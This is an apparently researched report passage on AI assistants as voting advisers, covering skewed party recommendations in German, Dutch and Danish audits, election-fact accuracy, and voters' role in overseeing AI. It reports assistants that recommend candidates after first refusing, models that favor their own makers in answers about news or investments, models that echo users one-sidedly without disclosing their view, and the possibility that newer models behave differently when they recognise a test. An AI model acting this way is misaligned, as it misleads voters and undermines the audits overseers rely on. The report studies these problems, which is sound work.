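Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the voters. The expert model recommended it to about 19 percent, and just under 15 percent had voted for it. Die Linke, on the far left, received under 2 percent of Gemini's recommendations and 5 percent of the expert model's.

Gemini made most of its extra AfD recommendations to people whom the expert model matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the free-market FDP, and it recommended the Social Democrats to most of those matched with Die Linke. It usually identified the correct side of politics but picked the wrong party on that side. Most Germans would probably notice if an assistant recommended the AfD to them by mistake, because the party is so controversial, but fewer might notice a switch from Die Linke to the Social Democrats.

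Atkinson and Saproza can't say why Gemini favored the AfD. The party may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or the model may have placed the CDU/CSU closer to the center on immigration than the experts did. Gemini may also have chosen the party that pushes hardest in the voter's direction instead of the closest party, as some theories of voting hold that people do. For a voter at 8 on immigration, where 11 means the most restriction, it would then choose a party at 11 over one at 7.

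These results are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the whole test, 85 percent of voters got the same recommendation and 15 percent got a different one, but each party's total barely changed.

The design differs from real use in several ways. Atkinson and Saproza uploaded the voters' data in tables of 20 people, so Gemini may have judged some of them in relation to the others. They allowed only a party name as an answer, with no reasons, warnings or second choice. Their description of the tables lists each person's actual vote among the columns they kept, although they say elsewhere that the model received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini did have the votes, it may have matched them more often than it otherwise would have. They tested only one model, and Google has since released newer ones.

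### Dutch and Danish profiles

Two audits in other countries found skewed advice from a wider range of models. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French assistant Le Chat. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority created 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked the chatbots for advice. It used two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, as a benchmark.

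The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own announcement, *AP warns* (2025). Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56 percent with opinion polls that gave the two parties 20 and 16 percent of the vote. This comparison understates the skew, because the test used the same number of profiles for each of the 15 parties in parliament. An adviser that matched every profile to its party would have named these two about 13 percent of the time.

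De León, Votta and colleagues report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that the chatbots hardly ever suggested the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB, even to voters whose positions matched the party's perfectly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said a chatbot may pick the party that looks like a safe choice for someone on the voter's side of politics. That would explain why the chatbots favoured the two largest parties, but not why they also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less press coverage, surprisingly often.

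The authority repeated the exercise for the municipal elections of March 2026. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth* lists ChatGPT and Claude among the chatbots tested. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local parties. A Dutch voter who cares mainly about a local issue, such as a bypass or a swimming pool, may therefore never hear of the party founded to deal with it.

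In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers in a voting advice application, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*. The table compares the three audits.

| Audit | Recommended too often | Recommended too rarely |
|---|---|---|
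| Germany, one model | AfD (far right) | Die Linke (far left), BSW (mixed) |
| Netherlands, four chatbots | PVV (far right), GroenLinks-PvdA (left), JA21 (right) | Christian Democrats, BBB and other smaller parties |
| Denmark, six model families | Red–Green Alliance (left), Moderates (center), Liberal Alliance (right) | Conservatives, Venstre and Denmark Democrats (all right of center) |

The Danish researchers also had the models answer the political questions themselves, and every model placed in the center or to the left of it. Yet assistants over-recommended parties on the right in all three countries. A model's own answers are evidently a poor guide to which parties it will recommend. Voters therefore cannot correct the advice with a simple rule, such as assuming that it always leans left.

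The Danish models relied only on their training data, much of it from English-language sources, so a chatbot that searches Danish websites might do better. Candidates also have more consistent opinions than most voters, which should have made them easier to match.

### Facts about candidates and voting

Many more voters ask for facts than for a recommendation, and audits of the facts that assistants give seem to disagree widely. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that experts judged 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to questions about the news, and that 90 percent of the answers about elections were flawed. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in January and February 2026 and found no errors.

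Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. Forum AI's 90 percent includes answers that had a clear partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the share with at least one factual error at nearly 36 percent. Even that share can be high when almost all the individual claims are correct. If an answer contains 20 separate claims and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked narrower questions about events that the BBC had reported the same day, and the best of the six chatbots they tested chose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time.

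States United asked simple questions, such as how to register and when the primary was. In its first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained errors. The answers improved in the second round, which covered fewer states but more kinds of question, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement. But when the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9 percent of the time. Voters can't choose a candidate they have never heard of, and they may not notice the omission because nothing in an incomplete list has to be false.

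de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, set a harder test in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. They asked six models about voting procedures in ten states, many of which had recently changed their rules or were fighting over them in court. In English, 29 percent of the answers were flawed. About 16 percent left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, and 12 percent were wrong or out of date. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

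Models in use in the same month differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark ranged from 66 down to 61 percent. In Spanish, the average fell from 71 to 55 percent. The models did much better when a question assumed something untrue, such as widespread fraud in mail voting. No model agreed with the false claim more than 4 percent of the time.

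The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They tested five of the six models through a developer interface rather than the apps that voters use, and those apps may have safeguards that the test bypassed.

Chatbots still had trouble with local details in the autumn. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48 percent of the guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 41 percent of all the guides had the right district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but mainly because they usually named no district.

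Newer models thus answer common factual questions better than those of 2025 did, but it is less clear whether their recommendations have improved. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, offer some reason for optimism. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash the parties' own explanations of their positions from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, and asked the models where a party stood on an issue. Three other models scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and appropriate confidence. For the German parties, the average score was 97 percent when the explanation was clear. It fell to 86 percent when the researchers removed the explanation, 85 percent when they made it vague and 80 percent when they added a contradictory passage.

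The scores also shifted with the party's name, which suggests that the models partly filled gaps with what they associated with that party. This would hurt small and local parties most, since they publish less. A good assistant with the right documents could probably avoid much of the skew in the German and Dutch audits, but nobody has yet rerun those audits with the newest models.

### Asking outright for a name

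The companies say they do not want their assistants to choose for people. According to Atkinson and Saproza, OpenAI wrote before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Anthropic as saying that users should get balanced answers that help them reach their own conclusions. In 2024 Google went further and blocked most election questions in its Gemini app. AlgorithmWatch, a European research group, found the block very effective, but Google's model still answered questions about German state elections through the developer interface (API), and 45 to 60 percent of those answers were inaccurate.

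Assistants generally follow these policies when the request is direct. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* describes a test in which none of six AI products named a candidate when asked "who should I vote for". ChatGPT offered a neutral comparison, and Gemini called the vote a personal choice.

Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed after a refusal. Erikson writes that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. In her own test, Claude named candidates to watch after she had told it very little about herself. The voters in Los Angeles and Atlanta who got past a first refusal needed only to add a goal or a criterion to their request.

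Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that two of seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. But the researchers used political quizzes, which a chatbot answers with its own opinions. Matching a voter's opinions to a party is a different task, and a later Gemini model did it thousands of times for Atkinson and Saproza. A company can, without contradicting itself, stop its assistant from volunteering political opinions and still let it compare candidates by a user's criteria. OpenAI's 2024 wording, however, ruled out recommending candidates altogether.

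Van der Burgt would like chatbots to refuse voting advice as firmly as they refuse to help build a weapon. Brazil's electoral court banned such advice outright in March 2026. Erikson objects that a ban also removes help from people who find party platforms hard to use, and the German results partly support her, since the least interested and least educated voters had the most to gain. A firm refusal would protect Dutch voters from badly skewed advice, and they can use good voting advice applications instead. An American choosing among school board candidates usually has no such tool.

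### Who would notice a mistake

Voters who know little about politics have more use for advice, but they also have more trouble detecting its errors. A German who follows politics and agrees with the CDU/CSU on most things would be surprised to see another party recommended and might ask why, while someone who doesn't know where the parties stand would have no reason to be surprised. The mammogram experiment found the same pattern among radiologists, whose experience made little difference except when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Atkinson and Saproza did not show the advice to any voters, so this is an inference, but it suggests that the least informed voters gain on average while being poorly equipped to protect themselves from bad advice.

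Some mistakes are easy to find without political knowledge. A voter in the 15 percent whose recommendation changed between Gemini's two runs could discover the problem by asking again. Asking again does not reveal a consistent bias, because the assistant repeats its answer, which then seems confirmed. Asking a second assistant may not help much either, since the Dutch authority found the same two parties at the top across the four chatbots it tested.

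Different assistants can also rely on the same source. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors in their voter guides to websites apparently produced by AI tools. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district after citing a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". The Inquirer reports that campaign strategists now publish more material in formats that chatbots favor, such as bullet points. Velez, the Columbia political scientist, expects candidates who are more vocal in the local press and online to benefit, because their views are easier to find.

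A better way to check an assistant's advice is to compare it with advice from a person or tool that works differently. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to an assistant and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then showed his choices to friends who were more involved in local politics, and they agreed with his reasoning. Dutch and German voters can also compare the assistant's advice with the results of a voting advice application, although they then have to answer 30 or more questions.

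A single voter cannot tell that an assistant recommends one party too often, because she sees only one recommendation, which may be reasonable for her. The skew appears only across hundreds of profiles. Someone has to audit assistants repeatedly on voters' behalf, because companies change their products without notice. Google replaced its written election summaries with lists of links in the middle of States United's study, and Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after Schaul and Duncan reported errors in them to the company.

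Voters also depend on someone having the power to act on test results. Before the Dutch municipal elections, local politicians complained that new AI-built voting aids recommended parties that were not on the ballot. The maker of one such aid, which ran on Claude, took it offline himself. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026), a record of written answers to parliament, the interior minister said that no Dutch body had the authority to act against unreliable AI voting aids.

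## Voters as overseers of AI: surveys and public votes

Dutch voters elect the parliament, which could give a regulator the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. If voters learn about this issue from AI assistants, the companies that would face the new rules are helping to inform voters about their own regulation. Delegating political judgment to AI assistants may therefore matter more for AI policy than for fishing quotas, where these companies have little at stake.

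### A circular argument

The argument has five steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

1. Democratic oversight of AI needs voters who can judge AI companies and the officials responsible for controlling them. This is an assumption, and people who expect regulators and courts to do most of the work dispute it.
2. Voters increasingly learn about politics through those companies' products. Surveys establish this only for a minority. In October 2026, 8 percent of American adults told Pew that they were using chatbots for election information.
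3. The companies gain or lose from what voters decide about AI. This is well established, since a tax, a ban or a safety rule changes their costs.
4. That interest affects what assistants tell voters. Researchers have shown that some models go easier on their own makers, but not that they slant answers about AI policy.
5. Voters who rely on assistants become worse at checking them. This is mostly assumed. In several short experiments people did somewhat worse alone after using AI, but nobody has tested voters after years of reliance.

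If all five hold, a slant in the companies' favor could last a long time, because the people who might correct it get their information from the same companies. If voters kept their ability to check, they could catch the slant. If assistants discussed AI policy fairly, voters might still lose skill, but the companies would gain no special protection from it.

Some people would object to the arrangement even if the answers were fair. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict of interest when its own interests influence how it designs features that affect users, even if no one is harmed. The paper is about companies' interest in keeping people engaged, but the same reasoning applies to their interest in the outcome of a vote.

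Democracies faced this problem before AI. Newspaper owners have always had a stake in laws about newspapers, yet democracies have regulated the press and broadcasters. However, outsiders have more trouble spotting slant in assistants, which mostly answer in private, than in editorials, which rival editors could read.

### What oversight asks of citizens

Citizens have four main tasks as overseers, and institutions can take over large parts of three of them.

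| Task | What citizens do | What they can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm | Complain about a higher power bill, a noisy site or a wrong answer about a voting deadline | Auditors test thousands of answers, and journalists connect separate complaints |
| Assigning responsibility | Work out whether a company, the council or the state made the decision | Courts decide who was at fault, and regulators demand internal records |
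| Weighing conflicting experts | Judge which experts know the subject and have reason to be honest | Agencies examine the technical evidence |
| Rewarding or punishing officials | Vote for or against the people who made or blocked the rules | Nothing, since only voters can do this |

Defenders of delegation can argue that most people have never read a drug trial or inspected a bridge, yet they take medicines and drive over bridges because agencies do the checking. Voters probably have as little need to know how a language model works as to know the name of the Chief Justice. On this view, AI oversight depends mainly on competent regulators, and a modest decline in voters' own judgment would do little damage.

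But voters help decide whether those regulators exist, what powers they have and who runs them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how the November elections changed state legislatures and regulatory agencies as well as Congress. In Texas, for example, the incoming agriculture commissioner had campaigned on supporting communities that fight data center projects. Voters also have to notice when an agency stops doing its job, because its officials are unlikely to report this themselves.

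The counter-reply is persuasive, but it leaves voters with less to do than the circularity argument implies, because they don't have to evaluate a model's safety tests themselves. They need to know whether an independent body does, and which politicians supported or opposed giving that body its powers. An assistant could help with both questions, and a slanted answer to either could do real damage.

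### What the public expects of AI

In a June survey of 3,488 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. A year earlier, 50 percent were more concerned, a difference about the size of the survey's margin of error. Many Americans also fear cognitive dependency, which critics of delegation warn about. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 56 percent had this fear, second only to the 64 percent who feared job losses.

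LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 percent of people in the same survey trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. More than 70 percent wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI (79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans).

This distrust could protect voters from a slanted assistant, but only if they distrust the product as well as the company, and they may not. Most Britons who used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election found them accurate. A later British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), found that 77 percent of respondents were enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70 percent were worried about the risks. At least 47 percent must therefore have been both, and these people may well keep asking a chatbot questions while distrusting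 its maker.

The public and the people who build AI disagree most about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of surveys in August 2026 in which Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff mostly the same questions.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff who responded |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
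| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The two groups, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public and the staff therefore seem to differ more in how much change they expect than in how they think about AI's effects.

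That difference could affect oversight. A voter who expects modest progress has little reason to vote based on candidates' views on AI, and by the time she changes her mind, the rules may be years late. The staff see new models before the public does, so their forecasts may be more accurate. But they chose to work for a company that benefits when people expect a great deal from AI, so their forecasts are a poor standard for judging everyone else's.

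Independent experts disagree with the public too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two groups in the United States, where 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. Yet 39 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years and only 19 percent expected more, so a voter who wanted to follow expert opinion on employment would have to choose which experts to follow. Expert opinion on elections would be easier to follow, because both groups expected AI to do harm.

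All these surveys measured hopes, fears and forecasts rather than knowledge, and people who are deeply worried about AI can still know little about how it is governed. Testing voters as overseers would require questions with right answers, such as whether the council or the state grants a data center its tax break, or whether any law requires a company to test a model before releasing it.

### How assistants discuss their makers

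The best evidence that a company's interests affect its models' answers comes from Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The 25 prompts ranged from requests for a summary to questions about whether to boycott the company. Other models scored each reply from 1 to 5, with higher scores for replies that were kinder to the company or left out damaging facts.

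A simple average would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are gentler about everyone. Finke and Casper used a statistical model to allow for both. In simplified form, they calculated:

partiality = (own models on own stories − own models on other stories) − (other models on own stories − other models on other stories)

Suppose one company's models average 3.0 on stories about that company and 2.5 on the rest, while other companies' models average 2.6 and 2.5 on the same two sets. The difference is 0.5 for the company's own models and 0.1 for the others, so the company's models are 0.4 points more favorable to their maker than the difference between the stories would explain. Dividing by 4, the width of the scale, gives a partiality of 0.10 out of a maximum of 1. The table gives the real results.

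| Company | Partiality (95% interval) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | 0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | 0.33 points |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | 0.19 points |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | 0.14 points |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | No detectable effect |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | No detectable effect |
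| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | No detectable effect |

Models from four of the seven companies favored their makers, mostly by a small amount. No user could notice a shift of 0.14 points in a single conversation. Finke and Casper needed thousands of replies to find it, which supports the view that overseers of AI need professional auditors. Even a voter with excellent judgment would have missed the slant, so a loss of skill does not explain why voters fail to notice it.

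At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. Perhaps the companies are improving, or perhaps newer models are better at recognising a test and behave differently in one. Finke and Casper can't say whether any company intended the partiality. A model might, for example, pick it up from training data that includes flattering internal documents.

Two of the 25 prompts asked about regulation, but Finke and Casper did not report separate results for them. They printed one reply, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, about a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. According to the reply, this was not a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper selected this reply because it was unusually favorable, so it does not show how the model typically answers.

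Favoritism also depends on the question. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mention that they might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, although OpenAI's models had been more lenient toward OpenAI in the news test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so they were more likely to find its biases than those of its rivals.

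A model could at least warn the user. In the news test, only two models, both Claude models, sometimes mentioned that Anthropic had made them and advised the user to be skeptical. In the bubble test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but seldom admitted that its estimate was biased. A voter who reads such a warning still doesn't know how much to adjust the answer, or whether the model has already tried to.

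A voter could also ask a rival company's assistant, which should help with favoritism toward a single company but not with a bias shared across the industry. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate salaries for various jobs. When they changed only the job title to one related to AI, the estimates rose by about 10 percent. If assistants were similarly optimistic about the jobs and tax revenue from a data center, a Boulder City resident could consult three of them and get the same inflated forecast. Nobody has shown that they are, and the salary finding may not apply to ballot questions.

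Other biases could work against the industry. In a test reported in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70 percent of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34 percent of the time when it was framed as new. This preference would help the companies where no AI rules exist, but it would have hurt them in Boulder City because the charter already kept data centers off the land.

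Assistants may also just follow the user. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models, including 20 about how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side. Then they asked for help thinking the question through, once as a user who leaned toward the model's side and once as a user who leaned the other way. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that backed the model's own side. From each pair of scores, Pradhan and colleagues calculated two numbers:

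model's influence = (score for agreeing user + score for disagreeing user) / 2

user's influence = (score for agreeing user − score for disagreeing user) / 2

Grok 4.6 opposed cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. It scored +4 in both cases, so the model's influence was 4 and the user's was 0. A model that fully backed each user's view would score +4 and −4, so its influence would be 0 and the user's would be 4.

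On 50 public policy questions, Grok averaged 1.52 for its own influence and 1.41 for the user's. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly went along with the user, averaging 0.30 or less for their own influence and about 3 for the user's. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in almost 90% of replies.

These results do not fit well with the idea that companies use assistants to impose their opinions. A resident who already disliked data centers would have got a better case against them from GPT-5.6 Terra, even if OpenAI would have preferred a yes vote. She might have become more confident without meeting a serious objection, which would harm her judgment without helping the company. However, every user in the test stated a leaning, and a voter who knows little about AI policy may not have one. The test does not show which way the models would influence her.

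Across all subjects, 85 percent of the replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly did not mention that the model had a view. A user could easily mistake such a reply for a neutral assessment.

Researchers do not seem to have published a test of assistants' answers about AI regulation that reports those answers separately. They could build one from real bills, asking about each bill as written and again with the industry changed, so that a duty to report accidents applied to drug makers instead of AI developers. They could also vary whether the bill would burden the assistant's maker or a competitor, and include undecided users. If an assistant raised more objections to the AI version, or to bills that burdened its own maker, that would give some direct support to the missing part of the circularity argument.

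### The data center votes of November 2026

Voters in many American towns acted as overseers of the data center industry on November 3, 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centers. The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

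Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Voters in Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities approved outright bans, while those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Organisers presumably sought votes where they expected to win, so the 41 places may not be typical. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so opposition was not confined to a few well-organised towns.

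The results are hard to reconcile with the most alarming version of the circularity argument. Almost half of American adults were using chatbots by February 2026. Whatever those chatbots told people about data centers, voters still rejected the centers, which the chatbot companies badly need.

Assistants are also unlikely to have caused the result. In Boulder City, nearly 71 percent voted no. Even if 8 percent of voters, the national share who consulted an assistant, had all switched from yes to no because of it, no would still have won without assistants, with about 63 percent. About 21 percent of voters would have had to change sides to reverse the outcome. Local use may have been higher, but there are no figures for how many people in these towns asked an assistant about the measures, or what answers they got.

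The vote tallies don't show whether voters judged well. Voters had understandable reasons for opposing data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI's expansion, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and years of work by Black environmental organisers. But data centers can also bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue. A resident who weighed all of this and one who had only seen a yard sign could have cast the same vote. A Sunbury voter who thought the measure would stop every data center would have misread it, since it still allows smaller ones.

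Nor do 40 results amount to 40 independent judgments, because voters in different towns had probably seen much of the same national coverage.

Some evidence suggests that voters assigned responsibility as well as noticing harm. Ruddock quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, as saying that rural Texans understood that the same people were closing their schools and giving billions to data centers. The research group Good Jobs First puts the projected cost of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers at close to $3.3 billion, so the complaint about public money has a factual basis. Rodriguez is a campaigner, though, and Texans who elected critics of data centers may have chosen them for other reasons.

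Data centers are also an unusually easy part of AI to oversee. Residents can see the building, hear its cooling system and read their electricity bills, and they can often find out which council approved it. A local ban, however, has no effect on how a company trains its models or what its assistant tells people about politics. Voters are much less likely to notice those problems themselves. They depend on researchers to test whether an assistant treats its maker leniently, and on journalists to report the results.

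## Trials of assistant designs that keep users thinking

Audits can catch an assistant that favors its maker, but they don't give voters practice in judging for themselves. Companies and civic groups could encourage that practice by changing how assistants answer. Researchers have tried six main approaches: telling users how heavily they rely on the assistant, asking for users' views before answering, limiting answers to vetted sources, adding a chat window to a voting advice application, warning users about persuasion, and helping groups deliberate.

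### One rent-control question, six answers

In November 2024, Californians voted on Proposition 33, which would have let cities and counties impose rent control on single-family homes and newly built housing. Supporters said it would protect tenants, and critics warned that it might discourage construction. Suppose a renter asks an assistant how to vote on a measure like this and mentions that her rent keeps rising. An ordinary assistant might suggest voting yes. The table shows how each of the six designs might answer.

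| Design | What the assistant might do | Part of competence she could exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on reliance | Recommends a vote, then adds: "This is the third measure I've weighed for you. You set the goal, but I compared the arguments." | Willingness to make an effort |
| Asking before telling | Asks: "Which matters more to you, lower rents for today's tenants or more homes later? Which way do you lean, and why?" | Reasoning about trade-offs |
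| Vetted sources | Explains, with a link to the official guide, that a yes vote would let her city limit rents on newer buildings but would not itself set a limit | Factual knowledge |
| Chat in a voting advice application | Explains the current law, gives equally many arguments on each side, then asks whether she agrees with rent control on new housing | Factual knowledge, reasoning about trade-offs |
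| Warning | Says before answering: "I can sound confident and still give you only one side." | Knowing when to doubt |
| Group deliberation | Asks for her view, shows her a landlord's objections and drafts a statement for the group to revise | Reasoning about trade-offs |

A user can avoid nearly all of the thinking these designs ask for. Typing an answer like "lower rents" takes two seconds, and ignoring a warning takes even less. Researchers therefore have to test whether a design changes what people do, and whether people can do more without it afterwards.

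### Feedback on reliance

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones alone. One group practised without AI. The other four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked.

Two of these four groups received feedback after every problem. A language model read each person's chat and wrote three short notes on how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice in the next problems. A chart showed how much of the work the assistant had done. The feedback never included instructions to ask for less help.

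The researchers also tested a reward of points, which had no cash value. One group received only the reward, and another received both the reward and feedback. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Practice problems solved | Unaided test problems solved |
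|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that had feedback with the two that had AI but no feedback. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of solving a test problem (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33).

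The effects look smaller as percentages than as odds ratios. Averaged over the groups, requests for full answers fell from about 16.5 to 11.5 percent of problems, and test scores rose from 60 to about 65.5 percent, or a third of a question out of six. The odds ratios look larger because they estimate the change for a person of a given ability, and the participants' abilities varied widely. Both results were significant in the one-sided tests the researchers had planned in advance, but would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-sided tests.

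Feedback seems to have worked by keeping people from making a habit of asking for full answers. At least one full answer was requested by 38 percent of people with feedback and 39 percent of people with AI only. But after asking for one, people with feedback did so again on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people without it. Feedback did not make people detectably better at predicting their own test scores, so it may do little to help voters recognise what they don't know.

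The reward had no significant effect on either outcome. People who received it without feedback sought help on about a quarter fewer problems than the AI-only group, but when they did, they still asked for the full answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people who received only feedback. The reward may have discouraged people from using the assistant without teaching them to use it differently.

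AI alone did not significantly lower test scores either, although the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.42 to 1.51). Liu and colleagues found a loss with similar problems, but most of their participants said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. Fewer than 40 percent of Maier and colleagues' AI-only group ever asked for a full answer. Having to ask may have kept people practicing, but the trial could not measure this because no group had an assistant that gave full answers without being asked.

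Feedback brought people back only to about the level of the group without AI. Unlike voters, participants also knew they would face an unaided test, and they took it within minutes.

### Asking before telling

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested "cognitive forcing", which aims to make people think before they rely on an AI's advice. People had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than when the AI simply explained its advice, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

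People who can catch an assistant's wrong suggestions may still not learn to decide without it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found that people making decisions about nutrition did not learn from AI advice, even when they made their own choice before seeing it. They did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation and left the conclusion to them. This suggests that the renter would learn more from an explanation of how rent control affects construction than if the assistant asked for her guess and then told her how to vote.

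Later researchers have tried having the assistant ask questions. Maier and colleagues describe a creativity experiment in which a language model asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of producing ideas for them. The quality of the ideas did not drop and people felt the ideas were their own, but the work felt harder. In the same review, they note that designers have found it easier to reduce overreliance than to get people to rely on AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

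The large AI companies now offer study modes that use guiding questions, including ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. They resemble the tutor in the Turkish school trial and Arthos, the chatbot that Jaidka and Furniturewala instructed to act as a tutor on political issues. But users have to choose these modes, and a voter trying to finish a ballot has little reason to do so.

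### Answers from vetted sources

Some designers improve the information users get without trying to change their habits. Their software searches a fixed collection of documents, and the language model writes its answer from the passages the search finds. Ordinary assistants could be better at directing voters to official sources, since ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information*.

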